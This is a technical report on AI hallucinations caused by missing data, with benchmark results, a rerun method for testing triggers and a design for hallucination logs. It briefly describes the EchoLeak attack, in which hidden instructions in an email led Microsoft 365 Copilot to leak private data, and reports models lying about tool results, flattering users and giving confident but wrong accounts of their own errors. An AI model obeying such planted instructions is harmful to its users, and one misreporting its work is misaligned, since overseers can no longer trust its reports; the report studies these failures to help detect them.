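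These models are now old, and newer ones do much better on at least one version of the problem. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) tests models with 204 questions about a metric that does not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%, so it still failed almost one question in five. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but in an agentic set-up, so its result is not directly comparable.

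### An AI tool for patient records

When software selects the material to summarise, the user may not know how much it has left out. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, at seven hospitals. It summarises patients' records inside the record software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an account of their preprint, the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and on average used 5.8% of the available notes.

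To check the summaries, the researchers built an AI detector that split each one into single facts. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts. They then ran it on the other 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

The validation is weak support for a figure quoted to two decimal places. The detector disagreed with the physicians on about nine of the 295 facts. If it was wrong about as often in the full sample, and every mistake was a false alarm, the true rate would be nearer 9%. If it mostly missed errors, the true rate would be higher than 12%.

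A flagged fact may be an ordinary medical inference, although Yesil Science describes flagged facts as invented. The number flagged depends heavily on whether the detector accepts such inferences. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study from the medical software company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) generated clinical notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. An AI judge that required explicit support in the transcript flagged 35.2% of the claims. A second judge, which accepted synonyms and reasonable diagnoses, flagged 9.1%, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. Augnito sells such software and benefits from the lower figure, but the human annotators' similar result supports it. The hospital detector agreed closely with physicians, which suggests that it was less strict than Augnito's first judge.

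The reported results do not show that leaving out 94% of the notes caused the tool to invent facts. Many notes may be repetitive or irrelevant to the summary, and a tool can also garble the notes it does use. Comparing hallucination rates between summaries that drew on small and large shares of the record would help show whether the omissions contributed.

When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so a clinician who reruns it and sees an error disappear learns little about what caused it. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

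### Whether web search helps

Web search can supply a fact that is missing from both the model and the user's files. It helps a great deal on short questions with clear answers. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web search, and its accuracy reached 95.1% with it, a figure cited in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). Scores on Google's FACTS benchmark are also higher with search, though its memory and search tests use different questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% and 83.8%.

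Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because such tests had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

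An automated judge then takes up to five claims from each answer, finds the cited sources and checks their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole answer. Fan and colleagues ran all 200 programming conversations and 100 from each of the other fields.

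| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming were slightly higher with search, but the differences are too small to mean much.

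Search was much better at preventing invented references than at making models report their sources accurately. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even if a citation leads to a real paper on the right subject, that paper may not support the claim.

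Part of the reason is another gap in the context. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs directly from the links in their search results, so a model can have a paper's title and a short extract but not its findings. Fan and colleagues think Claude's citations supported its claims more often probably because Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages, while GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often.

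The HalluHard rates count unsupported claims, some of which may be true, on questions that the researchers chose to be difficult, so they are not the share of a chatbot's statements that are false. OpenAI counted factual errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic and reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law and finance. Both results can be right, and the more relevant one for an organisation is the one whose questions more closely resemble its own. On about 120 claims from research answers, the HalluHard judge's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

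A search can also make an unsupported answer more likely by returning near-matches. For example, if an employee asks an internal chatbot how much parental leave contractors get, and the company has a policy only for permanent staff, the search may return that policy and the chatbot may apply it to contractors.

1. The search program ranks passages by similarity to the question. It returns the staff policy, because that is the closest text it has.
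2. The passage contains "parental leave" and a number of weeks. The context now looks like one that answers the question.
3. The model gives that number for contractors and cites a real document.

An empty result would have made the gap obvious. This fits Jung and Gonen's observation that web search often helps chatbots abstain when asked about invented concepts, which have no near-matches to find.

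Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate test of 350 short questions. Models abstained more often when asked about made-up artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess but too few for a correct answer. Retrieved near-matches might have the same effect, but this test concerned recall from training data, so it is indirect evidence for the parental leave example.

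Errors can also persist through a conversation because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Restoring a missing file partway through may therefore not be enough, and starting a new conversation is safer.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to check the input before the model runs. If text extraction returns nothing from a 60-page file, ordinary software can detect that and request another copy. Hetzscholdt's essay goes further, proposing that systems report what they actually read. Such a report could list the pages extracted, where the text was cut, and the passages the search supplied. In the hospital case, it would have shown clinicians that a summary drew on about one note in 17.

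The report should come from the software that handled the file, not from the model. OpenAI monitors models for deception, including lies about what their tools returned, and a model can invent a list of what it read as easily as a summary. The case for these reports is good, but no one has yet measured how many hallucinations they prevent. They also require the teams responsible for uploads, search and the chat window to tell one another about failures.

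Another easy change is to give every output format a way to report missing data. A form that accepts only an integer should also accept a code for "no image received". GPT-5.2's deleted-image rate was 88.8% with strict formats and 54% with lenient ones, which suggests that this change can help a lot but is not enough by itself. GPT-5.1's rates were nearly equal, so the benefit depends on the model.

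Checking whether the context is sufficient catches cases in which the file arrived but lacks the answer. The simplest rule is to abstain in all such cases, but this would also discard correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' tests, 35–62% of the answers that models gave with insufficient context were right. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and had the model abstain when the combined score fell below a threshold. The share of correct answers among the questions a model still answered rose by 2–10%.

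The gain varied by model and dataset. It exceeded 10% for Google's Gemma 27B on one dataset, at settings where the model answered few questions. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the sufficiency verdict made no difference. The check also requires at least one extra model call per question. For open models, estimating confidence meant sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether an answer was correct, which would be too expensive for many products.

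The smaller model that judged sufficiency in this experiment could not process long texts, so the researchers split them into pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepted the context if any one piece was sufficient. This method could wrongly reject a document that answers the question if one necessary fact is on page 2 and another is on page 40.

Fine-tuning was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. In some versions, they made this replacement only where the context was insufficient. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more than they abstained. Mistral 3 could learn to abstain more, but it then gave fewer correct answers.

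An answer is easier to check if the model must quote the sentence that supports each claim. A simple text search can then confirm that the sentence is in the file, and an answer about a file that never arrived will fail immediately. However, the search doesn't show whether the quotation supports the claim. In the parental leave example, the model could quote the staff policy word for word and still be wrong about contractors.

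HalluHard required models to cite their sources, but they still made unsupported claims at high rates, so their answers still need checking. Fan and colleagues did not run the same questions without the citation requirement, so their results do not show whether it reduced hallucination. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check ten research answers because they first had to understand the papers. HalluHard's automated judge took far less effort and cost about a third as much as a judge using OpenAI's own web search, but its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim differed from the students' about one time in eight.

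## What a hallucination trigger is, and how to test for one

A model that gives a wrong answer when a file is missing might have made the same mistake with the file. To find out whether the missing file led to the error, an investigator has to run the request repeatedly, with and without the file, and compare how often the model gets it wrong.

### Trigger, root cause, correlate and harm

In an invented example, a resident asks a city office's assistant what a fence permit costs. The software should add the city's fee schedule to the context, but the file fails to load. The assistant replies that the permit costs $140, but the real fee is $185.

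A trigger is a condition of a request that, when changed, changes the hallucination rate. The missing fee schedule is a trigger if the assistant invents fees less often when the file is there. The definition uses a rate because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce an invented fee on one run and an abstention on the next.

The root cause is the lasting property of the model, data or system that allows the trigger to produce a hallucination. In this example, the software sends the question to the model even when the file fails to load, and the model tends to give a figure instead of abstaining. Reloading the file would correct this answer, but the next failed load could have the same result.

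Other branches of engineering make a similar distinction. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 separates a "triggering condition" in a driving scenario from the insufficiency it sets off in the vehicle's system. For example, low sun could be a triggering condition for a camera that handles glare badly. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Removal* describes a scheme for classifying software defects in which triggers are what allow defects to surface.

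A correlate predicts hallucinations without affecting them. Suppose the assistant invents most of its fees on Monday mornings, because weekend maintenance often stops the file from loading. If the Monday requests were rerun on Thursday with the file still missing, the assistant would invent fees at about the same rate.

The harm is the result of the answer, such as the city rejecting an application because the resident paid $45 too little. Harm doesn't reliably show whether a trigger was present. If the assistant had happened to guess $185, nobody would have been harmed, but the file would still have been missing.

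Under this definition, one request can have several triggers. If adding an instruction makes the model invent fewer fees, the lack of that instruction is also a trigger. The definition doesn't determine which trigger to fix.

### Hard cases

Some conditions matter only in combination. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google's Gemma-3-27B. A user asked the model to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. The researchers renamed the function's two inputs and ran each version 30 times.

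| First input | Second input | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| max | min | 87% |
| a | min | about 17% |
| max | offset | about 7% |
| a | b | 3% |

Changing either name in the original script removes most of the errors, so both names are triggers. It is better to start from the request that failed, because an investigator who started from the neutral names and added one suspected name at a time would have seen much smaller effects.

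That approach misses the trigger when either of two conditions is enough by itself to cause the hallucination. Suppose one instruction tells the assistant always to give a figure, and its output form accepts only numbers. Changing either one alone has no effect because the other still leads the assistant to give a number, so the trigger is the pair. If no single change lowers the hallucination rate, the next step is to change conditions two at a time.

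A hallucination that appears once in 50 runs is also difficult to test because it recurs so rarely. If its true rate is 2%, there is a 67% chance that 20 reruns will not reproduce it, and it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An 80% chance of showing that a change halved the rate to 1% would require about 2,300 runs of each version. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by investigating only behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. An organisation that can't ignore a rare error could run several hundred similar requests with and without the suspected condition, though this tests the condition's general effect, not its effect on the original request.

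Finally, a provider may replace the model overnight, which can change the hallucination rate even if the resident's question and the missing file stay the same. The model's version is better treated as part of the root cause than as a trigger, because it belongs to the system and applies to every request. A test result holds only for the version tested. If the old version is no longer available, reruns can show what triggers hallucinations in the new version, but not what triggered the original answer.

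A new model may not remove the problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts designed to provoke hallucinations. Eleven prompts caused hallucinations in every model, and ten caused them in none. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in results.

### The rerun procedure

1. **Preserve the exact input and settings.** The input is everything the model received, including hidden instructions, earlier messages, retrieved passages and error messages from tools. A screenshot of the chat leaves most of this out. The settings include the model version and the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens.
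2. **Decide what counts.** Write a yes-or-no question that someone can answer from a single response, such as "Does it state a fee that differs from the city's schedule?" Use the same question for every version of the request.
3. **Rerun the request unchanged.** Start a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers do not affect later ones. This gives the baseline rate.
4. **Supply the missing data.** Leave everything else as it was.
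5. **Change other conditions one at a time.** Include some that seem unlikely to matter.
6. **Compare the rates.** Allow for chance, then repeat the most important comparison with new runs.

Alternating between versions on the same day is safest. If all the runs without the file are on Monday and all the runs with it are on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model could produce a difference unrelated to the file.

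Step 5 should cover the wording as well as the data. *HACK* (2025) used personas and deliberate typos to make models hallucinate about facts they had learned. *Tone Matters* (2026) tested models that interpret images on the same task in five increasingly forceful wordings, with the temperature and other sampling settings fixed.

The idea of changing as little as possible comes from software debugging. *Causal Testing* (2018) looks for a passing test that differs as little as possible from the failing one, since the difference may reveal the cause. The paper concludes that for some defects, even such a test would not help a developer understand what went wrong.

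Karvonen and colleagues automated most of this procedure in a system called CHIVE. One AI model reads 30 responses to each prompt, flags unexpected behaviour and sets the yes-or-no question. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, generating a new batch of responses each time, and another model answers the question for every response. An investigation costs about $1–2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. When the researchers repeated the edits, about 90% had the same effect.

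In one of their two cases involving missing data, a model invented a file name when it needed one to use a tool. The trigger was an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. This resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour when a strict output format left it no way to report a missing image.

In the other case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, but did not name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc".

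### The permit fee example

Suppose the city office in the example reruns the resident's question in three versions, 20 times each, and none of the invented fees matches the real one.

| Version | Invented a fee | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee schedule missing | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Fee schedule present | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1–24% |
| Fee schedule missing, with an instruction to report missing files | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |

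The interval gives a plausible range for the rate the office would find if it could run the request indefinitely. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and rates near zero. For 1 error in 20 runs, it gives a range from −5% to 15%, although a rate can't be negative. For 0 in 20, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, although 20 runs without the error don't prove that it can never happen. The Wilson interval for 0 in 20 extends from 0% to 16%.

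**File missing or present.** The rates differ by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 36 to 81 points from combining the two Wilson intervals. The missing file is therefore a trigger. Attaching any document might have made the model less likely to invent fees, so this comparison does not show that the fees in the file made the difference. The office could test this by attaching its parking charges instead. The model also invented one fee with the file present, which suggests that loading the file reliably will not prevent every error.

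When the file is missing, adding the instruction reduces invented fees by 45 percentage points, with an interval of 14 to 66. The instruction almost certainly helps, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

The rate is 20 points higher with the instruction alone than with the file, but the interval runs from −3 to 42 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the true rates are 25% and 5%, about 50 runs of each version would probably be enough to detect the difference. Even if the rates were equal, the file would be the better fix, because it lets the assistant answer the resident's question.

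These results apply to one question about one permit. They also do not prove what happened in the original conversation, since the assistant occasionally invents a fee even with the file. The reruns do not show why the file failed to load or why the software sent the question anyway.

Testing many conditions also makes a false alarm more likely. If an office tests 15 conditions that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. This is why the last step of the procedure requires new runs.

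### Asking the model why it made the error

Asking the assistant why it invented the fee is much quicker than testing, but the reason it gives may be wrong, even though it is usually plausible. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model produces this reason in a separate computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. The model may construct a likely story from the answer alone.

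Karvonen and colleagues found an example in the small model Qwen3-8B. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs. In its reasoning before answering, it wrote that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

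They also tested explanations on a larger scale by showing a second model a conversation and asking it to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. Seeing the first model's explanation of its own behaviour did not improve the predictions. Models trained on the results of earlier investigations produced explanations that helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

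Explanations that sound self-critical are no more reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their errors after learning the right answer. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when the texts were presented blind. This shows that an eloquent admission of error is not a sign of good judgement. It does not show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its errors, because each session was independent.

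Some evidence is more favourable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people and AI judges predict a model's answers to related questions, although how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed those questions.

Another approach is to ask a model what change to the input would alter its answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten open models and found that larger ones were much better at it. The researchers still recommend testing the suggested changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that, without further instructions, models tend to suggest changes that are trivially certain to alter the answer, which reveals little about what the answer depended on.

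A model's explanation is therefore best used as a source of conditions to test, and other models can suggest conditions too. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to two Claude models, and at least 60% of the time the models' first three guesses included the cause that earlier researchers had reported.

Looking inside the model did not replace reruns either. The same researchers gave a predictor three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, and none improved its predictions. In the Twitch case, the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen "xqc" because the streamer was famous.

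### Published classifications of causes

Classifying the causes of hallucination can suggest what to test and who should fix the problem. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts causes by whether they arise in data, training or use. For each of ten root causes, it lists a trigger condition and the kind of hallucination that results. In one entry, the cause is low-quality training data, the trigger is a lack of evidence or sources, and the result is fabricated facts and false citations.

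Separating root causes from triggers is useful, but an organisation that rents a model can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The assistant might have invented the permit fee because of poor training data, bad fine-tuning or a question outside what it had learned, and the wrong answer would look the same in each case.

In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) classify the causes of hallucination by whether they come from the model, its training data or the context, and link each source to possible fixes. For example, they suggest rewriting vague prompts and using retrieval when the model's knowledge is outdated.

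This is more practical for most organisations, because they control the context and can test it directly. The permit fee would go under context at first, and the reruns would support that choice. According to the paper, the categories are not meant to assign a single definitive root cause to each error. Its case study, on extracting data from financial documents, lists fewer hallucinations among the benefits but gives no before-and-after rates.

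The two classifications differ on temperature. Lamba and colleagues warn that a low temperature can make a model repeat wrong facts more confidently, while Pesaranghader and Li recommend lowering the temperature because a high one can make the model produce false statements. Both effects are possible, so an investigator would have to rerun the request at different temperatures to learn which applies.

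Agents carry out a task over many steps, so their hallucinations need to be classified by step, because an early error can spoil every step after it. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight types of hallucination for agents that operate software through its screen, such as seeing a button that does not exist. Several types often occur together. The paper also judges an agent only against what the agent could have known. By that standard, the permit assistant was at fault for stating a fee, but not for lacking that information.

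### AgentHallu: finding the step that went wrong

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can find the step responsible for an agent's hallucination. They collected 693 records of agents at work, 443 of which ended in a hallucinated answer. The records come from seven agent frameworks and average 7.6 steps. The tasks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and the use of software tools.

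The responsible step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would lead to a right final answer once the agent redoes the later steps. This definition is close to that of a trigger and has a similar problem with combinations. If an agent makes two unrelated errors and would repeat the second even after someone corrected the first, correcting either one alone leaves the final answer wrong, so no step qualifies.

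Ten annotators with graduate-level training labelled the records. They sorted the errors into five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) with 14 subtypes. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a record contained a hallucination, but only 81.9% on its category and 77.9% on the responsible step. They identified that step by reading each record and tracing the error back, without rerunning the agent with the step corrected.

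The researchers then gave the records to 13 models. The table shows how often some of them found the responsible step.

| Model | All hallucinations | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 64.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4% | 44.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 57.6% | 4.9% |
| Average of five proprietary models | 35.7% | 54.9% | 11.6% |
| Average of eight open models | 10.9% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
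| Random choice | 8.7% | 10.3% | 7.2% |

The proprietary models' average score on tool-use errors was 11.6%, though the paper's abstract can be read as giving that figure as the best model's score. Tool-use errors include leaving out a necessary tool and giving a tool the wrong input. They matter for investigations of missing data because agents often get their data through tools.

The responsible step was harder to find in longer records. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of records with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time and asking after each whether a hallucination had occurred raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

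These figures probably understate how well models would do on ordinary records. Liu, Yang and colleagues removed every record on which four AI judges fully agreed, which left the harder ones, and the models tested are more than a year old. The results may also be biased towards the top scorer, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 drafted the model solutions that guided the annotators.

An organisation could still use a model to suggest which step to examine first. The organisation could then correct that step, rerun the rest of the task several times and see whether the final answer improves.

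## What a hallucination log should record, and how entries lead to fixes

A hallucination log is a structured record of hallucinations, their triggers and what the organisation did about them. A good entry lets someone who never saw the original conversation reproduce the error, and check months later that the fix still works. Both require rerunning the failed request, which is possible only if the organisation kept the exact input and settings.

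### Published guidance

To address "Confabulation", NIST's voluntary framework suggests that organisations record and track reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts. NIST defines an AI incident as an event that contributes to harm, so a log of incidents alone would leave out near-misses that are worth recording. If a clerk spots a wrong permit fee before the resident pays, there is no incident, but the assistant may give the next resident the same wrong fee.

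Other actions with this label include monitoring a system for confabulation after release, looking for cases where it fails, checking the sources it cites, and documenting the results of methods for explaining a model's output. One of these methods, altering the prompt, resembles the rerun procedure.

The framework lists some equally useful actions under labels other than "Confabulation", so a search for that term alone would miss them. After-action assessments, which check whether an organisation followed its incident procedures and whether they worked, are under information security. Post-mortems to find root causes are under harmful content and human-AI interaction.

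NIST also suggests a minimum set of fields for an incident report: system ID, title, reporter, system or source, "data reported" (possibly a misprint for "date reported"), date of incident, description, impacts and the people affected. These are enough to count incidents and send them to the right team, but not to rerun one, because there is no field for the prompt, the files or the model version. In a separate passage on logging, NIST does mention version histories, change records and metadata as useful to incident responders.

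Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a fuller set of information for finding out why an agent failed:

- **Activity logs** cover everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including hidden instructions, retrieved text and any written reasoning.
- **System documentation** covers the exact version of the model and the product, settings such as temperature, and a history of changes.
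- **Tool information** covers what each tool could do, what it returned, what state it was in and any errors.

One of their examples involves missing data. A customer support agent looks up a customer's past orders to give personalized advice. Sometimes the order system refuses the request because it has received too many, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone reading the conversation would see only a bland answer and would need the tool's error record to find the cause.

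Their case study of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the lack of this information limits an investigation. The flaw let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories describe the attack but omit the logs, so Ezell and colleagues could say only that Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Similarly, without logs, someone investigating a hallucination about a missing file can't tell whether the model received no sign that the file was missing or received an error message and answered anyway.

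### The fields and the reasons for them

**Prompt and context.** Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the complete input, which an investigator needs for any rerun. They also recommend keeping a separate log for each part of the software. If a file is missing, these logs can show whether it was lost during upload, text extraction or search.

**Model version and settings.** This field also comes from the same proposal. The version should cover the hidden instructions and surrounding software as well as the model, because small changes can combine to cause a problem. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together.

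**Files and tools expected and received.** Ezell and colleagues cover what the tools returned. This report adds what was expected, which is probably the most important part of the entry when data is missing. Someone has to record this because a log of what arrived doesn't show what is missing.

**False statement and evidence against it.** Separate fields are better for these than NIST's "description" field, which could hold both. The entry should quote the statement exactly and identify the document that contradicts it, with its date. Otherwise, once the city changes its fees, nobody can tell whether the old answer was wrong when the assistant gave it.

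**Kind of missing data.** This field, which neither source includes, uses the distinctions introduced earlier, such as a fact later than the training cutoff, a thing that does not exist, or a file the model never received. It needs an "unknown" option because the person filling in the log usually can't check the training data.

**Tested trigger.** This field, also an addition, should give the number of runs and errors for each version of the request. An untested suspicion belongs in the notes, since a later reader might otherwise mistake it for a result.

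**How someone found the error.** NIST asks who reported an incident. The log should also record the method, because complaints and random checks support different conclusions about how common the problem is.

**Consequence.** NIST's fields for impacts and affected people cover this. "None known" is a valid entry for a near-miss.

**Owner, fix and retest.** For security incidents, NIST suggests measuring how often an organisation carries out the resulting recommendations. Applying this to hallucinations is an inference, but it is easy to defend because an entry without an owner is likely to stay open. The owner should have the authority to change whatever failed.

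### A completed entry

This is how the city office might fill in an entry for the invented permit fee. The details are as fictional as the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | H-014. Answer given 3 March 2026, reported 10 March |
| Prompt and context | "How much is a fence permit?", first message in the conversation. Complete input saved in the restricted archive |
| Model and settings | Model version of 12 January 2026, temperature 0.7, hidden instructions version 8 |
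| Files and tools expected | 2026 fee schedule |
| Files and tools received | None. The file server timed out, and the software passed no error message to the model |
| False statement | "A fence permit costs $140." |
| Evidence against it | 2026 fee schedule, in force on 3 March: $185 |
| Kind of missing data | File that should have been in the context |
| Tested trigger | Missing fee schedule. Invented fee in 14 of 20 runs without it and 1 of 20 with it |
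| Root cause | The software sends the question even when the file fails to load, and the model tends to give a figure |
| How found | A permit clerk noticed an underpayment |
| Consequence | The resident paid $45 too little and the city rejected the application. The office has told the resident the correct fee |
| Owner | Manager of the file-loading software |
| Fix | If the schedule fails to load, the software sends a fixed reply with the permit desk's phone number and does not call the model |
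| Retest, original wording | No invented fees in 100 runs with the file server switched off |
| Retest, other wordings | Invented fee in 7 of 100 runs, all from 2 of the 20 wordings |
| Status | Open |

The entry is still open because the fix was incomplete. The software loads the fee schedule only when it classifies a question as being about fees. It did not classify "What will I owe the city for a fence?" that way, so it did not try to load the file and never detected that it was missing. The office now has to load the schedule for every permit question.

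The single invented fee with the schedule present needs an entry of its own, because this fix does not address it.

### Errors that never reach the log

A log of reported errors does not give a hallucination rate. Twelve entries in a month could come from 100 requests or 100,000. Entries may also rise only because the office has added a more visible "report a problem" button.

The larger difficulty is that users report only the errors they notice. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading in the summary that the study had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analysed poems about environmental change written in community workshops. It did not examine memory, and the paper contained no such figure. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper, and he thinks a precise number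 like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. In the experiment, by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each chose a sample question and received an answer containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

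The experiment also compared three prompts to check the answer (a small warning icon, a button people had to click before continuing, and an optional button) with no prompt. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much the button itself affected their trust.

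Liao and Sundar measured belief, not whether people would report an error. But someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it, so users of a more conversational assistant could report fewer errors even if it doesn't make fewer errors.

Users probably also report errors unevenly across subjects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein (2026) studied how people judge AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. People checked answers selectively and were sceptical of medical answers whether or not they came with sources or a confidence level. A log that relies on user reports may therefore contain many medical errors and few gardening errors, even if the assistant is equally unreliable on both.

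In the same experiment, showing sources or a confidence level changed people's first impressions of an answer. Adding either to a chatbot could therefore change the number of reports even if the hallucination rate stays the same.

### Random checks

The remedy is to check a random sample of answers, including ones nobody complained about. NIST suggests having people review a sample of real traffic. It suggests this only for measuring denigrating content, but the same method works for hallucinations.

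Suppose the city's assistant answers 10,000 requests in a month and users report 12 false answers. Staff draw 300 answers at random, compare them with official documents and find six false ones. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. That range implies about 90 to 430 false answers in the month, so users reported between 3% and 13% of them.

A random sample of this size is poor at finding rare triggers. If the fee schedule fails to load for 100 of the 10,000 requests, only about three of those requests will be in the sample. The office can check all 100 separately, using the software's error records to find them, but it then has to combine the results correctly:

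1. Of the 100 requests with a failed load, 60 led to false answers.
2. Of 300 random requests from the other 9,900, four led to false answers. That is 1.3%, or about 132 of the 9,900.
3. The total is about 192 false answers in 10,000 requests, or 1.9%.

Combining the two samples would give a misleading rate of 16% (64 false answers in 400), because requests with a failed load make up a quarter of the checked answers but only 1% of the traffic.

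People checking answers need the relevant documents, because a fluent false answer can mislead them as easily as it can mislead a user. They should also mark unsupported answers that happen to be true, since the same trigger that causes false answers may have caused these too.

### Privacy, retention and blame

A complete record of a request may contain a resident's name, address or medical history. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who need it. The city could let anyone in the office read the log entry but allow only a few people to open the archived input.

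Redaction can remove the trigger, just as renaming two inputs in a script made most of Gemma's errors disappear. Replacing a resident's name with "[REDACTED]" might do the same. A safer approach is to substitute an invented name of the same kind, then rerun the redacted version to check that it still produces the error at about the original rate. If it doesn't, the investigators need the original.

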